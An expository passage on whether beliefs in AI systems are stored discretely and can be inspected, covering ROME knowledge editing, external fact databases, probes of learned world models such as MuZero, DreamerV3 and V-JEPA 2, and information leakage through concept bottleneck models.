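An attempt to locate a single belief can also fail. Ramsey and colleagues argue that common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete. A person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same, and it makes sense to ask which belief led to a particular action. In their example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train home, and Inspector Clouseau suspects he is lying. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either fact would expose the lie, and common sense assumes that there is a definite answer about which one he used.

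An insurer makes the same assumption when it asks why a robot left the back door open. Perhaps the robot believed that a neighbour was about to return a ladder, and also that the lock was jammed. Whether the insurer pays the claim might depend on which belief the robot acted on.

Many older models of human memory have discrete beliefs. In a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, each remembered statement has its own node. A researcher can delete one statement without touching the others, or trace which ones a search activated. Ramsey and colleagues built a very small neural network to show that a trained network can lack discrete beliefs. It had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, with 73 adjustable weights and biases in total. They trained it to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for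 every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

No part of this network represented a single statement. Each answer depended on many weights and several hidden units, and each weight affected many answers. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, and found that its weights differed throughout from those of the first. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular answer.

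The comparison between the two networks does not show that learning one more statement has to change weights throughout a network, because networks trained separately can differ that much even when they learn exactly the same statements. The network's makers also acknowledged that it was a toy, and they defended only the conditional claim that if human memory works like this, the common-sense picture of beliefs is in serious trouble. Critics replied that people can learn where the car keys are from one sentence, without massive retraining.

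A language model can do this too. If someone tells it that the keys are in the refrigerator, it can use that fact for the rest of the conversation while its weights stay the same. The new belief is in the activations, where beliefs can be fairly discrete. In their beaker experiment, Li, Nye and Andreas replaced the activations for one beaker, and T5 usually went on as if only that beaker had changed. Many numbers together represented the beaker's contents, so a belief can be discrete without having a single unit to itself. The experiment does not show whether long-term knowledge in the weights is also discrete.

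### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Knowledge editing tests this directly. Researchers try to change one belief in a trained language model by altering some of its weights, then check what else changes. If the model stores its beliefs discretely, some edit should change the chosen belief and whatever the model infers from it without changing unrelated beliefs.

The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Chalmers describes how they looked for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-J, a language model. They first recorded the model's activations as it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then ran it again with corrupted activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer gave the right answer, and restored the original activations one point at a time to see which ones brought back "Paris". The last layer mattered most, as expected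 so close to the output, but certain activations in a middle layer also had a large effect. The researchers then changed the weights of this middle layer so that the model tended to produce "Rome".

After the edit, the model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, so the new location affected its answer to a different question. Ramsey and colleagues' toy network gives little reason to expect that a change at one place could have this effect.

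But the edit worked in only one direction. When the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that edits seem to apply to words more than to concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* cites a related failure, in which changing a fact about cheese did not change what the model represented about particular kinds of cheese.

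The one-way result makes sense if the edited layer works like an index arranged by subject. The words "Eiffel Tower" lead the model to the altered entry, where it retrieves "Rome", but a question that starts from Rome doesn't lead it there. On this reading, ROME found a discrete link from one phrase to another, which is less than a belief, because someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can also answer questions that start from Rome. The edited representation therefore meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for use but not their standard for coherence.

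An alternative explanation is that GPT-J stored the fact in several places and the researchers edited only one of them. This would weaken the location premise, because an inspector who found the fact in the middle layer would have reason to stop searching before finding the other copies. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since a successful edit shows that a place matters but doesn't rule out others. GPT-J, released in 2021, is also far weaker than current models, so the result is limited evidence about how they store facts.

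Part of the failure would also occur in a database, because storing a statement explicitly makes it easy to change but doesn't by itself update what follows from it. The one-way problem would disappear, since a pattern search like Shakey's FETCH command could find an entry for the tower's location from either the tower or the city. But if another entry gave the tower's nearest airport, changing the city would leave that entry as it was, unless the system worked out the airport afresh each time.

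In *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett raises the same difficulty for people. He imagines surgeons inserting a belief into a patient's brain, and argues that beliefs are parts of wider systems of ideas, which a brain could not store as a library of sentences. Suppose engineers implant in a robot the belief that the back door is locked. If the robot then hears the door banging in the wind, it has to reject the belief, find another explanation for the noise, or hold two conflicting beliefs. If it keeps repeating "the back door is locked" while it fetches a wedge to stop the banging, it has learned a sentence, but its behaviour is evidence that it believes something else.

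### Facts in an external database

Engineers can also design a language model to look facts up in a database outside the network. In one version, the training text contains lookups, and the model learns to write a query where a sentence is about to give, for example, a person's birthplace. The database returns the answer, and the model continues from there. If training doesn't penalise errors in predicting the returned answers, it doesn't directly reward memorising them, but it does reward learning when to write a query and how to phrase it.

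The facts that are easiest to move out of the model's weights have a fixed form: a thing, a property and a value. For a household robot, these would include where the key hangs, who lives in the house and when the lock was last oiled. Grammar and the skill of composing a query stay in the weights, along with most of the knowledge that nobody would think to enter, such as that a person holding the key can open the door, or that zebras don't wear overcoats. The design therefore combines opposite corners of the table. An inspector could read where the key was, but would need other methods to find out what the robot expected a stranger to do with it.

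Facts stored outside the language model should be easier to edit. If an engineer changes the entry for the key from "kitchen hook" to "hall drawer", every answer that depends on looking up that entry will change, however the user phrases the question. Other entries that mention the kitchen hook will need separate corrections.

Deletion is less certain, because erasing an entry removes only the explicit copy. The network may have learned the same fact from training sentences that had no lookup attached, or it may be able to infer the fact from the remaining entries. If the residents have the key's location erased, but the database still records that the cleaner collects the key from the kitchen every Tuesday, the robot can make a good guess. An auditor could check for a second copy in the weights by disconnecting the database and asking the robot where the key is. If it still answers correctly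 more often than chance, the weights contain information about the key that erasing the entry does not remove.

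## Learned world models that are separate but hard to read

People can read a database because they choose its format. A learned simulator is also a separate component, but its format results from training, which usually rewards only accurate predictions. MuZero, DreamerV3 and the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) are influential designs of this kind. They meet the location premise because engineers know which networks contain the simulator. The information an inspector can find in those networks depends largely on what they were trained to predict.

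### MuZero and value equivalence

DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero's three connected functions. The representation function turns past observations, such as recent screens of a game, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next action, and a value, which estimates the total future reward.

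To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures. It starts from the hidden state for the current position, tries out actions with the dynamics function, and concentrates on branches that the prediction function rates highly. DeepMind used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

In training, an algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play and runs its moves through the dynamics function for five steps. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted value with the final result or later rewards, and the predicted policy with the better policy that the tree search found. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce these errors.

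The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen or match the game's true state. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Suppose engineers trained a household robot this way and rewarded it for keeping burglars out. Its hidden state would need to distinguish a locked door from an unlocked one, because future reward depends on the difference. But it could represent a key on the hook and a key in the drawer identically if the robot never had to fetch the key.

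Researchers call this looser match between model and world value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update estimates how good a state is by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

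Here A is the action that policy π picks in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, v gives each state a value, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The next state enters the formula only through its average value, so models that predict different futures can produce the same number.

For example, suppose a worn lock catches only half the time when the robot turns the key. A locked door is worth 10 and an unlocked one 0, with no immediate reward and no discount. The correct update is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A model could instead predict that turning the key always leaves the door "half locked", a state worth 5. Its update would also be 5, so the robot would plan equally well with it, but an inspector who decoded the model would find that it predicts a state no real lock can be in.

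A second value function would expose the error if it scored how easily the residents could escape a fire, with 0 for locked, 10 for unlocked and 2 for half locked. The correct update is still 5, but the faulty model gives 2. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of value-equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow. With all possible policies and functions, only the true model remains, provided it was among the candidates. Narrowing the class that far takes many constraints. In an environment with ten states and four actions, the transition probabilities have 360 degrees of freedom. Under Grimm and colleagues' bound, requiring a model to match the environment for two independent policies and five independent value functions can still leave up to 300 of them.

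They consider this freedom an advantage, because a network of limited size can leave out whatever doesn't affect its task. But an inspector may then find that a robot plans well with a model that omits or misdescribes much of the house.

### Boards and screens decoded from MuZero

Training on reward can still preserve much of the environment's state. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained a small MuZero on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true state has two numbers, the car's position and velocity, while MuZero's hidden state had four. In plots of the hidden states, the researchers could largely recognise the two-dimensional layout of the true states, but MuZero had warped it according to value. Some states with nearly the same position and velocity were far apart because one was much closer to success. The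 hidden states that MuZero computed from observations also lay in a different region from those it predicted, so a probe fitted to one kind might be inaccurate on the other.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. For positions like those late in training, the decoded stones in the board games were accurate. The decoded Atari screens had roughly the right outlines, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred, and the ball in Breakout, which is a few pixels wide but essential to the game, was missing.

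The pictures became less accurate as MuZero predicted further ahead. In Go and Gomoku, they stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurred after 20 steps. In the Atari games, predictions five steps ahead still followed the real game, but much longer ones did not. MuZero trains on five-step predictions, which may explain the difference.

MuZero played well despite these errors because it rates a move by averaging the values of many predicted states. In Go, the individual values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their average was much more accurate. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands.

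The decoded search trees also contained impossible positions. In Gomoku, MuZero's search included moves onto occupied points and continued some games after one side had won. The pictures of these positions were blurred, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. An inspector who decoded one might conclude that MuZero had not detected the end of the game, even though it had correctly predicted the winner. To explain a move, the inspector would need to look at the whole tree.

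The decoder probably makes MuZero look more readable than it normally is, because Guei and colleagues trained the two together. This training rewarded hidden states that the decoder could turn back into a picture. In Breakout, the decoded screens were mostly wrong when the decoder's error had a weight of 15 or less in training, and much better when it had a weight of 25 or more. Playing scores showed no clear trend across these settings, so making the hidden states more readable seems to have done little harm to play in this game.

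A belief that is read correctly may also be inaccurate. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies it has not encountered. The tree search partly avoids this problem by favouring actions to which the learned policy already assigns a high probability, for which the model is more accurate. An insurer who asked what a robot had expected to happen if it did something unusual, such as leaving through a window, would get an answer from the least reliable part of the model.

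### DreamerV3 and the reconstructed image

The DreamerV3 agent has to predict its observations as well as its reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes the six networks in DreamerV3's world model. A sequence model updates a running memory from the previous memory, latent state and action. An encoder combines this memory with the current image to produce a new latent state, and a dynamics predictor estimates the same latent state from the memory alone. The other three networks use the memory and the latent state to predict the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the image.

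According to *Hieros* (2023), training reduces a weighted sum of the errors in the predicted latent state, image, reward and continuation signal. The agent can then generate imagined sequences without using images. It starts from a remembered situation and chooses an action, the dynamics predictor supplies the next latent state, and the process repeats. The part of DreamerV3 that selects actions learns only from these sequences.

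Training DreamerV3 to reduce image error forces its hidden state to carry information about the observations, as *MuDreamer* (2024) points out. An inspector can therefore view the model's predictions as pictures without adding anything to the system. But the pictures show only what a camera would, so they can't reveal whether a closed door is locked. Training for reconstruction can also preserve detail that is irrelevant to planning, according to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026). For example, wallpaper can contribute more to the image error than a door's bolt because it covers far more pixels.

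None of these objectives gives a meaning to any particular number. DreamerV3's latent state includes discrete variables, each with a fixed set of unnamed categories. If engineers renumbered the categories and adjusted the other networks to match, every prediction would stay the same. An inspector still needs a probe to find out which category stands for "locked".

### Probes on two game simulators

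*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two other simulators that learn to predict game screens, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each screen into 16 symbols from a vocabulary of 512, then predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. DIAMOND generates the next screen by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang tested whether probes could recover the positions of the ball and paddles, and the score in Breakout, from activations recorded on 10,000 screens per game.

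Zhang measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative figure is worse than that. These are the best results for linear probes in Breakout:

| Source of the numbers | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
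| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe can read the paddle and the score from the raw pixels, so the near-perfect figures for both are weak evidence about the simulators. The ball is a better test, and its position was much easier to recover from both simulators than from the pixels. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, R² for the ball reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

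Inspecting DIAMOND required choosing a suitable layer and probe, as well as knowing which component to inspect. The narrow middle layer gave the 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, but a linear probe on one of the later layers scored −0.27. A small neural network used as a probe on that later layer scored 0.91. An inspector who tried only the linear probe there would have wrongly concluded that DIAMOND had lost track of the ball.

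Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations in Breakout along the directions that the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is weaker evidence that IRIS uses the representations than Zhang takes it to be, because the test measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Zhang also reports no comparison with shifts in random directions, and a large enough shift in almost any direction is likely to change a network's output.

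### Prediction without pictures

A JEPA predicts its own representation of the next observation, not the observation itself. Yann LeCun favours this approach because a network that predicts every pixel uses much of its capacity on irrelevant detail. An encoder turns each image into a latent vector, and a predictor uses the visible parts of a video to predict the latent vector of a hidden or future part. If the encoder gave every image the same vector, a failure researchers call collapse, the predictor would always be right but the representation would be useless. Training therefore needs some way to keep the vectors varied.

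*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent plans with such a model. During training, the predictor receives the current latent vector and an action, and the algorithm compares the predictor's output with the encoding of the image that followed. A second term in the objective prevents collapse. To plan, the agent encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final vector is as close as possible to the goal vector, and no step of this process produces a picture or a named quantity.

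Meta's V-JEPA 2 applies the idea to more than a million hours of internet video, and one version predicts the effects of a robot's actions. The model produces no picture that an inspector could compare with its latent vectors, which Liu (2026) calls a "structural interpretability gap" in *Probing the Latent World*. Liu tried to make the vectors easier to audit by sorting them into eight symbols, using an algorithm that had no labels for what the videos showed. The mix of symbols differed significantly between types of action, such as grasps at different angles. But the symbols carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the type of action, while a choice among eight symbols can carry up to three bits.

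Liu's explanation is that V-JEPA 2 represents what different actions have in common, which would mean its training worked. The sorting may also have been too coarse. Either way, someone would still have to look at the videos that produce symbol 5 to work out what it means.

### Motion spread over dozens of features

A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, stores each object's speed and direction as separate numbers. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for something similar in V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels. They first trained probes to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as one in which an object vanishes. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose sharply to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network.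 It declined again towards the output, so the final layer was not the best one to probe.

The researchers then used videos of a single rolling ball to study motion. Probes could read the ball's speed from early layers, but its heading only from about a third of the way through the network. To find out how widely the network spread information about heading, they trained a probe, removed the direction in activation space that it used, and trained another on what was left. They could repeat this about 40 to 50 times before the probes failed. When they tried to change the ball's heading by adjusting the activations along just one of these directions, the result was more than 80 degrees off target, little better than the 90 degrees expected by chance. Adjusting the activations along all of them together brought the error below half a degree.

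This experiment shows how V-JEPA 2 arranges the information, but not that the model uses it. The researchers measured success by decoding the ball's direction from the altered activations, and did not test whether altering them changed the future the model predicted.

The representation of direction also overlapped very little with the one that separated possible from impossible videos, but both depended on the same processing in the middle layers. When the researchers suppressed part of that processing, both could be read much less accurately, while the network's ability to classify still images barely changed. These results count somewhat against Ruthenis's argument that a world model will settle on one format that every module can use. The evidence is limited because V-JEPA 2's encoder does not have to serve a planner and many habits at once.

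Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with language models, where researchers can often control complex behaviour, such as refusing a request, through a single direction. By this measure, the separate simulator was harder to control than a language model, the opposite of what we would expect if beliefs were easier to inspect in a separate world model. The comparison is imperfect because refusing is close to a yes-or-no matter, while the direction of motion is an angle and needs at least two numbers. Joseph and colleagues also mention a network trained on physics simulations in which a few directions were enough to control physical behaviour, so the difficulty seems to depend on the training data and objective.

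### Recovery up to a rotation

Some researchers try to prove in advance that training will recover the right variables. This property, called identifiability, means that the learned representation matches the true variables up to a stated ambiguity. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove an identifiability result for LeJEPA, a version of JEPA with a simple objective.

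Their world has several true variables, which an unknown process, such as a camera, turns into observations. They make three general assumptions. The variables are independent, and each one changes independently of the others. Their distribution stays the same from one view to the next. Each variable's next value is some function of its current value plus independent random noise. For the guarantee, the variables must also follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and change according to

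z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where z is a variable's current value, z′ is its next value, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ is the correlation between successive views, a number between 0 and 1.

LeJEPA's objective has two terms. The alignment term makes the representations of two successive views as similar as possible. The Gaussianity term rules out collapse by requiring the representations as a whole to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and all have the same spread.

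With the spread fixed, making successive representations similar amounts to maximising the correlation between them. Klindt and colleagues divide each coordinate of the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to 1. The correlation between successive views is then

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Because ρ is below 1, its higher powers are smaller, so any nonlinear part lowers the correlation. If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. The best representation is therefore linear, and the Gaussianity term limits it further to a rotation of the true variables, possibly with a reflection.

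Rotating a representation preserves all its information, but the coordinates may no longer match individual variables. Suppose a door has position 3 and velocity 1, on scales where both vary equally. If training rotates them by 45 degrees, the representation contains (3 − 1)/√2, about 1.41, and (3 + 1)/√2, about 2.83. Neither number is the position or the velocity. A door with position 5 and velocity 3 would have the same first coordinate.

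An engineer can undo the rotation with labelled data, meaning moments for which someone has measured the true position and velocity. If the recovery is exact, the engineer needs as many sufficiently different moments as there are variables, which is two in this case. The method works only for quantities that someone has measured.

Planning does not remove the ambiguity. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the planning objective does not change under rotation, as with distance to a goal, the best plan in the rotated representation is also the best plan in the true variables. An agent can therefore choose the best plan even if none of its coordinates corresponds to a quantity people recognise.

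The ambiguity does matter to any person or program that examines only a few coordinates at a time. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover the individual variables instead of a rotation of them. Its tests include simple predictive models limited to one or two inputs per output. These models fit well when each coordinate is a physical variable, but they become systematically wrong after a rotation, which mixes all the variables into every coordinate.

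### A robot arm with and without a goal

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet their three general assumptions, linear recovery is guaranteed only when the variables are Gaussian. Many facts about a house don't meet the conditions for this guarantee. A lock has two states, so its state doesn't follow a bell curve, and a door's next position depends on its velocity, so the two don't change independently.

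Klindt and colleagues tested LeJEPA on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles at random from a Gaussian distribution, as if the arm were exploring without a goal, the true angles accounted for up to 95% of the variation in the representation (an R² of 0.95). When they instead used images from 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent moved the arm towards targets, the true angles accounted for at most half of the variation (an R² of 0.5).

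Probes for a single joint sometimes did better than this total suggests, with R² as high as 0.80 for one joint and 0.87 for the other. The results depended heavily on how far apart in time the paired images were. With images one frame apart, R² was 0.71 for the first joint but −0.03 for the second, so testing only the first joint would have missed the failure on the second. The goal-directed data violated several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which violation lowered the scores.

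This is a practical problem, because a working robot mostly collects goal-directed data. Klindt and colleagues suggest training on exploration that resembles a random walk, but few people would want a household robot to behave that way.

A later revision of the paper left the robot-arm figures unchanged but extended the tests with artificial data from 1,024 to 4,096 variables. LeJEPA recovered even the largest set almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9994, once the researchers increased the number of examples in each training step. The revision also examines the effect of choosing the wrong number of coordinates. With eight true variables and fewer than eight coordinates, LeJEPA kept some of the information intact and lost most of the rest, and nobody can yet predict which part it will keep. Engineers can detect the shortage without labels by adding coordinates until the representation no longer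 uses them all fully. They would then know how many variables there are, which would help a little in working out what a reading leaves out.

### Sparse representations

Changing the training objective can make a latent representation easier to interpret. Kuang and colleagues' JEPA, LpWM, learns sparse vectors, in which many numbers are exactly zero. Rotating these vectors would generally make the zeros nonzero, so requiring sparsity limits how training can mix the variables.

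In one experiment, a dot moved through zones with different rules of motion. The pattern of zero and non-zero numbers in the model's vector identified the zone as accurately as the full vector did, while the sizes of the numbers were better for finding the dot's position. The pattern changed at the zone boundaries even when nothing in the image marked them, so an inspector could notice a change before knowing what had changed.

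The pattern did not always track what an inspector would care about. In a task where a robot gripper moved a cube, changes in the pattern at first correlated strongly with the gripper's movement (0.87) but hardly at all with whether the gripper was touching the cube (0.05). Kuang and colleagues then added a training term that encouraged the pattern to stay stable over time. The correlation with contact rose to 0.61 and the correlation with the cube's movement to 0.80, while planning success did not change. As with MuZero's decoder, the engineers had to add something deliberately to make the model easier to read, but doing so had little downside.

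### Replaying the simulator

A separate simulator is easier to inspect in some ways even when nobody can read its variables, because its inputs and outputs are known. It takes in an observation and an action and produces a latent state. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, a tool that uses this common structure to apply the same analyses to several kinds of world model, including Dreamer and IRIS. The tool records the activations at each time step, runs the simulator forward from any recorded state, and replays a recorded sequence with chosen activations changed. Its recording layer adds about 12% to the time per step when inactive, which Challagundla and colleagues consider low enough to leave it in place during normal operation.

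After a burglary, an insurer could use such recordings to run the simulator forward twice from the robot's latent state at eleven o'clock, once with the action "check the back door" and once with "return to the charging dock". If the simulator predicts rewards, as DreamerV3's does, the insurer could compare the predicted rewards without decoding any latent variable. A large difference would suggest that the simulator represented something at the back door that affected reward, but the insurer couldn't tell from this whether it was an open lock or a cat that needed feeding.

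WorldModelLens can also measure surprise, the difference between the latent state that the simulator predicted and the one it computed after the next observation arrived. A jump in surprise at 2:14 would show the insurer when the house stopped matching the simulator's predictions, and so which few seconds of activations to probe first. So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, a model of still images that takes no actions, and have not yet completed the same work on Dreamer at full scale.

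## Interpretable bottlenecks and what can leak through them

Engineers who want a learned model with readable variables can choose the variables in advance and make every prediction pass through them. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, writes this structure, an interpretable bottleneck, as two functions:

c = f(x)

y = g(c)

The input x might be a camera image, c is a list of readable variables, and y is the prediction. A household robot's list might include "back door locked", "key on hook" and "resident at home". The first function, f, is usually a neural network, and nobody needs to be able to read it. The second function, g, receives only c, so a person who reads c should know everything about the input that can affect the prediction.

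In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts, such as beak shape for a program that identifies birds, and label training examples with them. The training algorithm corrects errors in the model's concept predictions as well as in its final prediction. A person can later change a concept's value by hand, for example from "locked" to "unlocked", and see how the final prediction changes. In an ordinary network, researchers have to find the activations that represent the concept before they can try this.

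### Twenty concepts and 320 bits

How much an inspector learns from c depends on what the network passes to g. Suppose the robot has 20 yes/no concepts. Their labels have 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million, so they carry at most 20 bits of information. But a network normally computes each concept as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.93, and passes on that number. If each number uses 16 bits, the 20 numbers can carry up to 320 bits, and an inspector who reads only "yes" or "no" could miss 300 of them.

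Leakage is information that a readable variable carries beyond what its label describes. For example, the robot's network might output 0.97 for "back door locked" when the garden is empty and 0.91 when someone is standing in it. Both numbers mean "yes", but if g has learned the difference, the robot's actions depend on whether someone is in the garden, even though none of its listed concepts is about people.

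This can happen without anyone intending it. Training f and g together reinforces any signal between them that improves the prediction. If the list lacks a concept needed for the task, the model can encode it in the spare decimals with little penalty. The usual penalty for errors in a yes/no concept is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is 0.03 for a probability of 0.97 and 0.09 for 0.91. A modest gain in the final prediction could outweigh that difference, and the concept's measured accuracy would not fall.

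The 320 bits are an upper limit, because noise makes the last digits unusable and the network may not learn to use most of the others. The decimals also legitimately express uncertainty, so an inspector who sees a single 0.91 can't tell whether the network is slightly less sure about the lock or has detected someone in the garden.

One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which limits the channel to 20 bits. The network could then pass extra information only by getting some concepts wrong, which a test of concept accuracy could detect. But rounding also discards uncertainty. If the robot is 60% sure that the door is locked, the concept is rounded to "locked" and the robot stays on its charger, although the door would be open on 40 of every 100 such nights. Rounding also makes training harder, because a small change to the network's weights usually leaves the rounded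 values unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no information about which way to adjust the weights.

Engineers can also estimate leakage by rounding the labels and training a new g on them. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% with the decimals to 80% with the rounded labels. The 15-point drop is an upper estimate of how much accuracy came from leaked information, because some of the drop would come from losing genuine uncertainty about the labels.

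### A bottleneck inside Dreamer

Balloch built a concept bottleneck into DreamerV3 and called the result a Concept Bottleneck World Model. It passes on much more than one number per concept. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the current input, w⁺ for the case where the concept is true and w⁻ for the case where it is false, as well as a probability p that it is true. It then passes on the mixture

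p × w⁺(x) + (1 − p) × w⁻(x)

This gives the later stages a richer representation but weakens the bottleneck. If an inspector sets p to 1 to assert that the door is locked, the concept's vector becomes w⁺(x), which still depends on the image. With 20 concepts and, say, 16 numbers in each vector, the most the channel can carry rises from 320 bits to 5,120.

The model also has a residual, an extra unnamed vector for whatever the concepts leave out. Balloch considers it unrealistic to expect a predefined list to cover everything that matters in a robot's environment. A term in the training objective penalises overlap between the residual and the named vectors, measured by their dot product. This discourages the residual from copying a concept, but it doesn't limit what else the residual can hold.

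Balloch trained the model on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The concepts mainly recorded which objects were in the scene. The trained model's average accuracy was 91.9%, even though many objects were small or partly hidden. This average is hard to interpret without knowing how common each object is, because always answering "absent" would usually be right for an object that appears in few scenes.

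The model also predicted images in which the main objects were clearly recognisable, which Balloch takes as a sign that the bottleneck did little harm to prediction. The images are also evidence of leakage. A list of the objects in a scene does not specify where the bowl is, so a decoder that received only the labels could not have drawn the bowl in the right place. The vectors must also have encoded positions, either in the residual or in the parts labelled with concepts unrelated to position.

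The concept labels still helped the model adapt to some changes in its task. Balloch compared the model with versions that had the same bottleneck but no labels, and changed the task after training. The labelled version adapted better when the robot had to grasp a different object, or when an object blocked or unblocked its path. All versions adapted about equally well when only the target's position changed, which is consistent with the labelled model having no concept for position.

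### Rules that cannot learn to read hidden signals

A spare decimal affects behaviour only if g has learned to respond to it, so engineers can prevent this kind of leakage by writing g themselves. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, with a design they call Concept-Grounded World Models. A neural network, the encoder, takes an image of a simple grid-based game and assigns each concept in each cell a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Hand-written rules then compute the next state. In the larger of the two games, which has six concepts and a grid of 9 by 15 cells, the state consists of 810 degrees of truth, each with a name.

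The rules are in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. One rule is

(agent₁,₂ ∧ right ∧ ¬wall₁,₃) → X agent₁,₃

It means that if the agent is in row 1, column 2 and moves right, and there is no wall in column 3, then at the next step (X) the agent is in column 3. To make the rules usable in training, Andreoni and colleagues replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and logical operations with arithmetic. "Not" subtracts a degree of truth from 1, and "and" multiplies two of them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The rules have no adjustable numbers. The decimals in the degrees of truth could still carry extra information, but the rules can only treat them as degrees of truth.

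For each recorded game, the encoder receives only a few facts about the whole sequence, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal or stepped on lava. It receives no labels for individual concepts, so the rest of its supervision comes from the rules. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall or a closed door to its right.

An encoder can also learn to satisfy such a rule by reporting no agent anywhere. Andreoni and colleagues therefore stop the training algorithm from changing the "if" part of a rule to make the rule true. They used the F1 score to measure how well the concepts matched the game. The score is 1 when the encoder finds every true instance of a concept and reports no false ones. In the larger game, the full method scored 1.00 and a version without this safeguard scored 0.25.

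As a second safeguard, the algorithm rewards the encoder for producing intermediate values during the first half of training, so that they don't settle at 0 or 1 too early. Without this reward, the F1 score in the larger game was 0.63. In this case, at least, the encoder needed intermediate values to learn, even though the finished concepts were almost perfectly binary.

### Named concepts compared with a probe

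The comparison that matters most for inspection is with LeWorldModel, a JEPA. It has no named concepts, so Andreoni and colleagues trained a linear probe to find them in its latent state. These are the F1 scores for the agent and the door, the two things in the larger game whose position or state changes:

| Recorded games used in training | Named concepts, current image | Named concepts, 40 steps ahead | Probe on LeWorldModel, current image | Probe on LeWorldModel, 40 steps ahead |
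|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
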